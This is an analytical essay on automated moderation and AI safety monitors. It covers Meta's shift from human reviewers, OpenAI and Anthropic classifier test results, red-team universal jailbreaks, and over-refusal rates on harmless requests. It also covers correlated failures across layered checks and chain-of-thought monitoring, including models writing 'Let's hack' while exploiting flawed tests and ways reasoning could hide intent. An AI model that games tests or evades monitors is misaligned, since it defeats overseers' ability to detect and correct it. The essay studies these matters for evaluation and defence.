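In March, Meta published much more striking figures from early tests. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Since the average improvements are so much smaller, the March examples probably show the systems at their best.

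An average can also hide a decline for some users. Suppose human reviewers make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 10% in every language, and the language model makes 87 errors, or 13% fewer. If 800 of the cases are in English and the model makes 64 errors in them, its error rate is 8% in English and 11.5% in other languages (23 errors in 200 cases). Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer errors even though speakers of those other languages had received worse decisions than before.

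These numbers are invented, but employees have described a similar problem. Infobae summarises interviews that the Guardian published on 25 November 2026, in which anonymous Meta workers said the automated systems misread context, especially outside English, and often removed content that should have stayed. Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size, leaving what one worker called "skeleton teams". The workers also said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision, even for people who knew someone at the company. Meta's promise that people make the final decision on account appeals could still be true if few users get that far.

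Insiders raised similar objections to the Financial Times, saying that the models still removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that Meta was moving too fast with too little oversight. heise online also reports a complaint, which Meta rejects, that the company has too few measures of the models' performance.

Outside counts are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026, according to Infobae. Of these, 514 took place on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The rise could reflect more wrongful takedowns, more people who know where to report them, or both. The group has not shown that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. It could document a response in only 98 of the 296 cases with a reported appeal, and it is unclear whether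 a person wrote those responses.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That percentage covers all content, most of which nobody would have considered removing. If people produced 200 billion posts, Meta could wrongly remove almost 200 million and still be below 0.1%. The percentage doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes, which is what a user whose post was removed would want to know.

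### How users' posts differ from a model's answers

Meta's experience applies only partly to chatbots. Removing a post silences a user in front of an audience, whereas blocking a ChatGPT answer withholds a service, since the answer is OpenAI's own product. OpenAI can also retrain the model to stop producing a certain kind of answer, while Meta has no such control over what people write.

Social media users can report harmful posts that the software misses. Meta relied on these reports in January 2025 when it stopped looking for minor violations. A chatbot's answer is usually read only by the person who asked for it, and someone who asked for instructions for a weapon is unlikely to report them. A chatbot developer that switched off its filters would therefore lose its main way of noticing harmful answers.

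The evidence available for judging a case also differs. A moderator who sees a short post may need to know how a particular community uses a joke or an insult. Chatbot users often explain what they want over many messages, although they can lie or use the chatbot to write fiction.

The two kinds of work are most similar when a company restricts an account. Both Meta and OpenAI must then judge a person's behaviour over time, and a mistake cuts the person off from a service. Meta's difficulties with appeals are therefore more relevant to the new ChatGPT pauses than to blocking a single answer.

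### The reasons for automating

Speed is the strongest reason to use software when harm occurs within seconds, as when a model is writing a dangerous answer. Meta's system also prevented an account takeover in which a thief logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step might look harmless to a reviewer, but the system detected the takeover from the combination. A review the next morning would have left the thief in control overnight.

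An instant decision is much less useful for a permanent ban, and speed also multiplies mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's number of false positives. Automation also doesn't speed up every part of the process. Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT* reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often warned parents too late, or not at all, about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It is unclear from the report whether software or people caused these failures, but they show that a system with automated detection can still respond slowly.

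The volume of content is a good reason to use software for the first review. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, reports that Meta removed more than 20 million posts in the second quarter of 2025 under its rules on violent and graphic content alone, 97% of them before they reached users. People could not have searched everything on Facebook and Instagram to find those posts. Language models may increase the volume further, because they let unskilled abusers produce many variations of a message.

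But a company partly controls how many cases need a decision, because it writes the rules, sets the threshold and chooses which violations to look for. Meta reduced its workload in January 2025 by relying on user reports to find minor violations. It also let language models clear obviously harmless posts, which eased the pressure on reviewers without replacing them. High volume is a better reason to let software clear harmless posts than to let it close accounts by itself.

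Inconsistency is a weakness of human review, and Meta's statistics contain an example. At the end of 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to new training and workflows for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. If Meta is right, the change in labelling raised the estimate by about half.

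Language models also vary in how they label abuse. A survey of published research by Google researchers, summarised in Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, describes human labellers as slow, expensive and inconsistent, but also cites evidence that toxicity scores from the same automated service varied significantly over time. Some models tend to miss abuse, others tend to flag too much, and their labels reflect different political leanings. Identical posts could therefore receive different verdicts before and after Meta replaces Gemini with Muse Spark.

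If a model misunderstands a word in one dialect, it will make the same mistake with everyone who uses the word, whereas a team of reviewers might include someone who knows better. Oversight Board (2024), a paper by the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that weak language skills and a poor grasp of context can lead to both too much enforcement and too little. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. However, a model can process a language without judging content in it well. Because Meta trained its models on reviewers' past decisions, the models may also have learned the reviewers' errors.

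Privacy is a better argument for automation at OpenAI than at Meta, since people write posts for others to see but may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Automatic screening spares most users from having an employee read their messages. But software can scan far more conversations than any staff could, and employees may still read the ones it flags, so a false positive can expose an innocent person's messages to a stranger. Removing the reviewer would prevent that exposure, but also remove someone who might have noticed the mistake.

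The Financial Times reported that the shift would save Meta billions of dollars a year, and its sources connected the savings with Meta's enormous spending on AI. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to better quality instead. Contractors go first, when Meta does not renew their companies' contracts. That order fits a financial motive, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the models do better work. Meta could have both motives, and its test results would not show which one determined the speed of the shift.

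The savings also depend on which model is used. Google's researchers estimate that the most advanced models cost orders of magnitude more per query than small ones trained to imitate them. Screening can cost a chatbot developer even less, as with Anthropic's probes. Wages are then the most obvious remaining cost to cut, although the developer could equally spend the money saved on screening on careful review of the few cases that might end in a ban.

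Other companies are making similar cuts. In July 2026 TikTok said it planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, as it adopted what it called "the latest technological innovations". RMIT reports that more than a thousand workers in the city could also lose their jobs in Meta's cuts, including 720 at a contractor for moderation and AI training.

One humane reason to automate this work is that it harms reviewers. Moderators for Meta, TikTok and YouTube have reported seeing beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. Users can scroll past such a video, but a former Facebook moderator explained that reviewers have to watch to the end and determine exactly where it breaks the rules. At one consultancy, 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another, some became addicted to graphic content or drifted towards extreme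 views after reading so much misinformation and hate speech. These cases show that the harm is serious, but not how common it is among moderators.

Chatbots depend on such work too. A 2023 Time investigation found that contractors in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling some of the most extreme material used to train an earlier ChatGPT model. An AI trainer for Meta described "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile" to test a model's safeguards. Automation therefore shifts some of the exposure to disturbing material from people who review live cases to people who label examples and test models. It can still reduce total exposure, because a model can apply what it learned from one set of labels to millions of later cases. The workers who supplied the labels may not benefit. In February 2026, more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs when Meta abruptly ended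 a contract.

Companies can also make the job less harmful. In a 2020 US legal settlement, Meta agreed to provide counselling for moderators. It also lets them blur images or remove the colour, although RMIT cites an Australian study that questions how well those techniques work. The case for automation is strongest for repetitive graphic material, which Meta says is better suited to technology. Hash matching, for example, can identify a known abuse image without anyone looking at it again. But reviewer trauma is a weak reason to let software decide what happens to an account when the user's intent is unclear, as with the dismissed man's messages about his manager. Those messages might disturb a reviewer, but they are less graphic than footage of a killing.

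## How accurate are the automated systems?

In tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' own monitors have caught most of the dangerous requests. The tests mainly concern biological and other weapons, and they rely heavily on difficult conversations that testers created for them. They show how well the monitors handle known kinds of attack, but not how many dangerous conversations get through in ordinary use.

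### OpenAI's biology monitors

The highest recall figure is for the reasoning monitor around o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent about a thousand hours on biological risks and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated how its blocking rules would have handled those conversations, the monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7%.

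Four misses are too few to estimate recall precisely. If the conversations were a random sample of such attempts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 97% to 99.6%. They probably weren't, since one tester can produce many similar conversations. The test also could not measure precision, because it contained only unsafe conversations and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

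The simulation left out people who change their approach after a block, and OpenAI said it relied on additional human monitoring to deal with them. Even with recall this high, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 73% chance of at least one success if each attempt independently had a 1.3% chance of getting through. That chance would be higher if they learned from each block, or lower if they lost their account after ten attempts.

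However, getting one answer past the monitor may not help an attacker much. In its work on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that causing serious harm would take weeks or months of persistent questioning. With a 1.3% chance of success per attempt, nobody would get ten particular answers past the monitor on the first try by luck. An attacker would need a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject, and a test on a fixed set of old conversations is poorly suited to finding new jailbreaks.

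For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested the two parts of the monitor separately.

| System | Test material | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3's reasoning monitor | 309 conversations that red-teamers marked unsafe | 98.7% | Not measured |
| ChatGPT agent's topic classifier | Text resembling real traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor | Deliberately hard cases, with labels from biology experts | 83.8% | 64.7% |

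In the table, OpenAI's reasoning monitor scored lower in July 2025 than in April, but the two tests were too different to show that it got worse. For the July test, OpenAI deliberately included successful attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so that version would have scored zero on them. Other cases lay on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology, where OpenAI acknowledges that experts don't fully agree about what to restrict. Some of the monitor's apparent errors may therefore be cases that experts could reasonably label either way.

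The topic classifier only had to recognise biology, dangerous or not. About a quarter of what it passed on had nothing to do with biology, which wasted some computing power but did not by itself block anyone.

The two parts of the monitor were tested on different material, so multiplying their recall figures, which gives 80%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous requests the whole monitor catches. The topic classifier may miss fewer than 4% of dangerous requests, because a detailed question about growing a virus is probably easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about a houseplant. It could also miss more if attackers disguise the subject.

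The reasoning monitor's precision matters more to users, because 35% of its flags on the hard cases were wrong. OpenAI said it had prioritized recall and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. The error rate should be lower on ordinary biology homework, which is easier to judge than the borderline cases in the test.

The monitor also has less to catch when the model itself refuses. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent, without the monitor, responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. If the monitor then caught 83.8% of the unsafe responses to the red-teamers' prompts, users would have received unsafe responses to about 2% of those prompts. The real figure would be higher if requests that get past the model also tend to get past the monitor.

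### What red-teamers got past the safeguards

Red-teaming can test all the layers together against people who change tactics when an attack fails. For ChatGPT agent, 16 experienced red-teamers sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each case, the company either fixed the problem before launch or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content.

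Sixteen out of 179 is not a 9% failure rate, because the red-teamers submitted conversations they thought were worth reporting, not every attempt the safeguards stopped. They also submitted 25 cases in which the model had been too cautious about safe biology.

Two outside organisations found further weaknesses. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, spent 40 hours on the system over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attackers past some of the defences but not all. But it considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing and repair. OpenAI patched all seven.

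OpenAI let the institute read the policy text and the reasoning monitors' chains of thought, which an ordinary attacker could not see. An outsider would therefore probably have found fewer than seven with the same effort. But the institute began its work on o3, the model in the 98.7% test, with an earlier version of the safeguards. High recall on a fixed set of conversations evidently does not rule out universal attacks.

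OpenAI also used the red-teamers to test its account enforcement, running two days of their traffic through its usual automated and human checks. Every red-teamer active on those days entered the high-risk queue, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. These accounts were easy to catch because the red-teamers had spent their time trying to obtain dangerous information. The exercise did not measure how many legitimate biologists would have entered the same queue.

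Anthropic's results make it possible to compare successive designs. In the bounty programme run by Cunningham and colleagues, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used language models to grade the answers, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

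| Anthropic system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail, as did one attack on the single exchange classifier. No participant managed this against either cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

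The final system's lead is also based on a single vulnerability. If it had been no better than the cascade before it, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none nearly half the time by chance. Even a system as weak as the oldest would have done this well about 12% of the time. The test conditions differed too, because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty payments as testing went on. Cunningham and colleagues argue that using different models made little difference to the first comparison, because the classifiers largely determine how hard the whole system is to break.

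Those numbers alone understate the effort needed to break the final system. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. On the oldest system, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four attacks that got it to answer every question.

An attack that a classifier misses can also be less harmful than it looks, because getting around the classifier often makes the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions on a difficult science test correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of attack. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that preserve even more of the model's ability.

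### How often they block harmless requests

Anthropic also measured refusals on real traffic. Throughout December 2025, it ran the final system on live conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users (a "shadow deployment"). The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

Both figures include refusals of harmful requests, so neither is a false-positive rate. Since the total also includes any mistaken refusals, the system wrongly refused at most 0.05% of traffic, which is encouragingly low. If very few people ask Claude about weapons, most of the refusals were probably mistakes.

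The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without probes, and its extra robustness may explain the small increase. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. This difference is not visible in an average over all users. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for every refusal, the system would refuse one in twenty of them, with the same overall rate of 0.05%.

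Refusals by the model itself can be a bigger nuisance than those by an external classifier. OpenAI tested o3 on harmless requests that touch on dangerous subjects, such as translating a sentence about building a bomb. The model complied with 84% of them, compared with 81% for the smaller o4-mini and 86% for the older o1. OpenAI chose these requests to provoke mistakes, so most people would see a refusal rate far below o3's 16%. But because the model itself refuses some harmless requests, loosening an external classifier would not restore every harmless answer.

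### Why most flags on a rare harm are wrong

A low base rate makes most flags wrong, as in the example of the dismissed man, and at a chatbot's scale it also creates an enormous amount of work for reviewers. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 96% of the dangerous conversations (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

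| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 100,959 | 99,899,041 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier catches 960 dangerous conversations, misses 40 and raises about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct because only one in 100,000 conversations is dangerous. The flags are still useful, since a flagged conversation is about 950 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random.

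Having a person read every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, would take about 8,400 hours. If the 100 million conversations are one day's traffic, the company would need about 1,050 people working eight-hour days, plus more to allow for holidays, training and second opinions. These reviewers would spend nearly all their time reading innocent users' private conversations.

A second automated check can shrink the queue. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the dangerous conversations, reviewers receive 864 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of these conversations are dangerous, and 20 people can read them all in a day. But the second check also wrongly clears 96 dangerous conversations, which raises the number missed from 40 to 136.

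A false-positive rate means little unless the volume of traffic is also known. At Anthropic's ceiling of 0.05%, a system could wrongly refuse up to 50,000 of every 100 million requests.

### A classifier for images of child abuse

Flags on rare material can be much more reliable than in this example. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced an image classifier in November 2026. The classifier examines the picture itself, so it can detect new material that hash matching would not recognise. In tests on images from live services, human reviewers confirmed 72% of its alerts as previously unknown abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. This may be partly because a reviewer can often recognise abuse from the picture alone, without having to guess the user's intent.

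Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier also flagged 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. OpenAI adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. This is the same improvement, since cutting 100 flags to 52 without changing the number of correct ones raises precision by a factor of 1.9. If the 72% applied to the same images, about 37% of the existing tool's flags would have been correct.

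None of these figures is a recall rate, and two tools that find the same number of abusive images can both miss many others. The comparison also depends on the existing tool used as the baseline. That may be the classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, that OpenAI was using in 2025 to look for new abuse material in uploads.

Accounts differ slightly on where the 48% comes from. Business Standard attributes it to early internal evaluations, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early testing with partners. El Observador mentions both internal and partner tests but calls the figure a company estimate. It is therefore better to treat the 48% as a promising early result than as a measurement of the classifier in full use.

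The results also apply only to images, so they do not measure how accurately OpenAI detects typed requests for abuse material. A false alarm about a typed request can now get a user suspended from ChatGPT for 24 hours, whereas one from the image classifier may take only a little of reviewers' time, because its score helps them decide what to look at first.

### Long conversations, other languages and context

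OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent's own refusals suggest that longer conversations are harder to handle. On the company's standard set of forbidden requests, the model avoided unsafe answers between 98.8% and 100% of the time, depending on the category. On a newer set of multi-message conversations that resemble real use, its scores fell to between 80.3% and 98.9%. Its score for sexual content involving minors fell from 100% to 85.4%.

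OpenAI deliberately made the second set harder, so length may not explain the whole decline. The scores are also for the model without its external monitors, and a language model did the grading. Even so, a near-perfect score on short requests was a poor predictor of how the model would handle a longer conversation.

In Anthropic's test on roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts, its probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues had cut each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result does not cover longer ones. They also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written part of the answer, and they acknowledge that this may make the probe look better than it is.

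There is less evidence on how accurate the systems are in different languages. Both of OpenAI's sets of forbidden requests include several languages, but the company reports scores by type of content, not by language. OpenAI did test o3 and ChatGPT agent language by language on questions about subjects such as science and law, but a model can do well on such questions in Swahili and still fail to recognise a threat in Swahili slang. The more direct warnings come from social media, where Meta's workers have described more mistakes outside English, though these concern posts rather than chatbot conversations.

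Automated systems can detect some harms only if they see enough of the surrounding text. In Anthropic's red-teaming, letting one classifier read the answer together with the prompt roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, although the comparison covered only 15 vulnerabilities. The model's reasoning can also provide context. In tests that OpenAI added to o3's system card in April 2026, monitors that could read the chain of thought were much better at detecting safety-relevant behaviour than monitors that saw only the model's actions. FAR.AI agreed that access to the reasoning makes monitoring more robust, but warned that ChatGPT agent's safeguards relied so heavily on this access that it could become a single point of failure.

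Context can also be spread over several conversations. OpenAI recognised that someone might ask for slightly more detail each time, or combine harmless pieces from separate sessions into something dangerous. It considered this risk low because of an experiment with novices, who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each participant took two 60-minute quizzes about making biological weapons, one with only ordinary web search and one with ChatGPT agent as well.

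| Subject of the quiz | Average score without ChatGPT agent | Average score with ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect a large effect and did not find one. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one, such as the difference of nearly six points on abrin. The bigger problem is that an hour is too short to show what a patient person could assemble from many separate conversations. OpenAI expected a real attempt to last weeks or months.

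### What outsiders could check

The companies produced almost all of these figures themselves. Constitutional Classifiers++ was written entirely by Anthropic staff. Its bounty participants were outsiders, but Anthropic wrote the rules and built the grading system. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI also attacked versions of Anthropic's system, but the counts in the paper's comparison come from Anthropic's own programme.

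Outsiders had a clearer role in testing ChatGPT agent. FAR.AI and the British institute found weaknesses that OpenAI then had to fix, though readers learn of these findings through OpenAI's own summary, which omits details that would help an attacker. The American institute also had early access, but OpenAI does not say how many weaknesses it found. Nobody outside the company can recalculate the recall of either biology monitor, because OpenAI did not publish the test conversations and their labels.

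The image classifier is easier to check because OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations, which can run it on images they already hold and have their own reviewers judge the alerts. Their results would show whether the 72% figure holds outside OpenAI's tests.

Published figures also go out of date when a company changes its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra has a different set of classifiers, so the July 2025 results for ChatGPT agent do not apply to it. Anthropic's refusal rate could change when the company trains a probe for another model.

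Recall on live traffic would remain hard to measure even if a company opened all its records. In the illustrative example, the 40 missed conversations are among almost 100 million that the classifier did not flag. An auditor who picked unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 2.5 million, on average, to find one missed conversation. At five minutes each, that would take more than 200,000 hours. The auditor could save time by starting with conversations that scored just below the threshold, but would then find mainly missed conversations that the classifier had almost flagged.

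## What are the risks of relying on them?

### Flags that lead to no action

An automated system that detects danger protects people only if the company acts on what it detects. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging in Raine v. OpenAI that the company's system detected the danger but the company failed to act.

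The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in real time for self-harm and other dangers. It says the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the company could have done so or sent messages to human reviewers.

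If the figures are right, OpenAI had much stronger evidence than a single flag. One flagged message might quote a song, but hundreds from the same account, arriving faster each month, are hard to explain that way. Even a company that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 messages to look at. A system that scores each message separately and keeps no count treats the 377th flag the same as the first. The complaint says OpenAI also had software that could analyse whole conversations, and argues that it would have revealed the danger, which implies that OpenAI did not use it on his conversations.

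The last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations for suicide. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software scored it at 0% for self-harm. His earlier messages would have made the photograph's meaning clear.

The parents blame the lack of action partly on OpenAI's instructions to its model. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced outright refusals with an instruction to let suicidal users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. The two cases differ because ending a chat could leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, but a human reviewer could still read a flagged conversation without ending it.

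OpenAI's policy also allowed fewer responses to self-harm flags. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that, at the time, the company flagged threats to other people but did not refer self-harm conversations to the police.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a court filing of 25 November 2025, the company said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also quotes OpenAI's claim that his "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals and the parents' figure of 377 flags could both be accurate,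 because a model can keep recommending a helpline while no other part of the system responds.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. A separate classifier could compensate for this, but only if its flags lead to a block or a review.

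The courts have not settled the dispute. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 such cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

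Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, a year after Adam. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI could flag dangerous conversations or restrict users, but neither intervened nor alerted them. Their claim doesn't make clear whether the software missed the conversation or flagged it to no effect. A suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University leaves a similar question open, alleging that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times.

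A flag can also reach a person without leading to a police report. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's system flagged the future attacker's account and the company closed it but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

OpenAI has since begun acting on some of its flags, including by ending chats flagged for violence and warning parents of teenagers, though Common Sense Media found the warnings unreliable. A company could show whether it acts on its flags by publishing, for each type of harm, how many accounts its software flagged repeatedly and how many of those it responded to.

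### Checks that fail on the same cases

Developers use several checks in case one fails. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI points out that a user seeking dangerous biological information would have to get past both the model's refusals and every layer of the monitor. An extra layer helps less if it fails on the same cases as the others.

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of dangerous requests, and either can block a request by itself. The chance that both miss is:

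*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checks each miss 5% of the requests they should catch and their errors are independent, the second still has a 5% chance of missing a request that the first missed. The chance that both miss a given request is then 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. If the second check tends to miss the same requests as the first, that chance can be much higher.

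| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both, out of 10,000 dangerous requests |
| --- | --- |
| 5% (independent errors) | 25 |
| 20% | 100 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 100% (identical errors) | 500 |

The two checks are almost certain to miss some of the same requests, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 requests are clear and 1,000 are hard, and that each check misses 1% of the clear ones (90) and 41% of the hard ones (410), or 5% overall. Even if the checks err independently within each group, they will both miss the same 169 or so requests, about 168 of them hard. That is nearly seven times the 25 expected from multiplying the overall rates.

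Similar training can make two safety systems more likely to miss the same cases. Two language models from one company may have learned from much of the same text and from labels based on the same policy, so a phrase that misleads one may also mislead the other. Anthropic, for example, has made some of the classifiers that guard its Claude models by fine-tuning smaller Claude models. Their common origin makes shared errors plausible, but only a test that counts the cases both models miss can show how common those errors are.

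Checks can also fail together if they rely on the same written policy. OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats to train ChatGPT agent to refuse requests, to build its monitor and to select accounts for human review. If the taxonomy left out a dangerous kind of help, the model might provide it, the monitor might allow it and the user's account might never reach a reviewer. OpenAI listed "incomplete policy coverage" among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit. It also acknowledged that experts' disagreements about what to restrict could let some high-risk content through, but considered this risk sufficiently small because its policy leaned towards blocking too much.

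FAR.AI found partial vulnerabilities when it tested ChatGPT agent, but none got past all the layers of safeguards, so the extra layers did help. However, the system card describes the monitoring of the agent's reasoning and tool use as "a potential single point of failure if compromised", so the strongest layer may also be the one whose failure would do the most damage.

Shared errors would also raise the earlier estimate that ChatGPT agent's monitor would let through unsafe responses to about 2% of the red-teamers' prompts. If the monitor caught only half of the unsafe responses that the model's training failed to prevent, the figure would be 6%.

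Adding an independent check reduces the share of dangerous requests missed, but adding a second stage to a cascade increases it, because the second stage sees only what the first flags. If each stage misses 5% of the dangerous requests it receives, the first misses 5% and the second misses 5% of the remaining 95%. Together they miss 9.75%, even if their errors are independent.

Developers can reduce shared errors by making their checks differ, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's separately trained refusals and Anthropic did by pairing a probe with a text classifier. In either case, the checks could still make the same mistakes, since the same people may have written the rules and chosen the tests for both checks.

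### A chain of thought that reveals less

Monitors that look for misbehaviour by the model itself depend heavily on its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this text offers a valuable but fragile way to watch AI systems. It is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The text is valuable because it can reveal misbehaviour. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

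A model might reveal its intentions in its chain of thought for two reasons. The first is necessity. Most advanced language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. Information flows up through the layers but can't flow back down except through the tokens the model writes. A calculation with too many successive steps to fit in the layers must therefore use the chain of thought as working memory. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

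Necessity is the firmer basis for monitoring, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning can't stop writing and still do the task. But it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could still leave out an incriminating part or use words in ways people don't understand. Korbak and colleagues also consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, particularly those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but an agent with enough access might do serious damage in one simple step.

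The paper describes four changes that could make chains of thought less informative:

- Much more training that rewards only the right result. Nothing in such training requires the reasoning to stay readable, and earlier research found that models trained this way can drift away from ordinary English.
- Training on the reasoning itself. If a developer rewards reasoning that is short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write text that earns the reward but reflects its decisions less faithfully.
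- Indirect pressure. Training a model to give agreeable answers may also change its reasoning, because the same internal weights help to produce both. Using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training could have a similar effect over several rounds.
- New designs that let a model carry out long reasoning in its activations, without writing it down.

Some of these changes could also make models safer or more useful. Korbak and colleagues accept that training on a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. They make no recommendation on whether users should see the chain of thought. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company worried about embarrassment or lawsuits might then train the reasoning to look safe.

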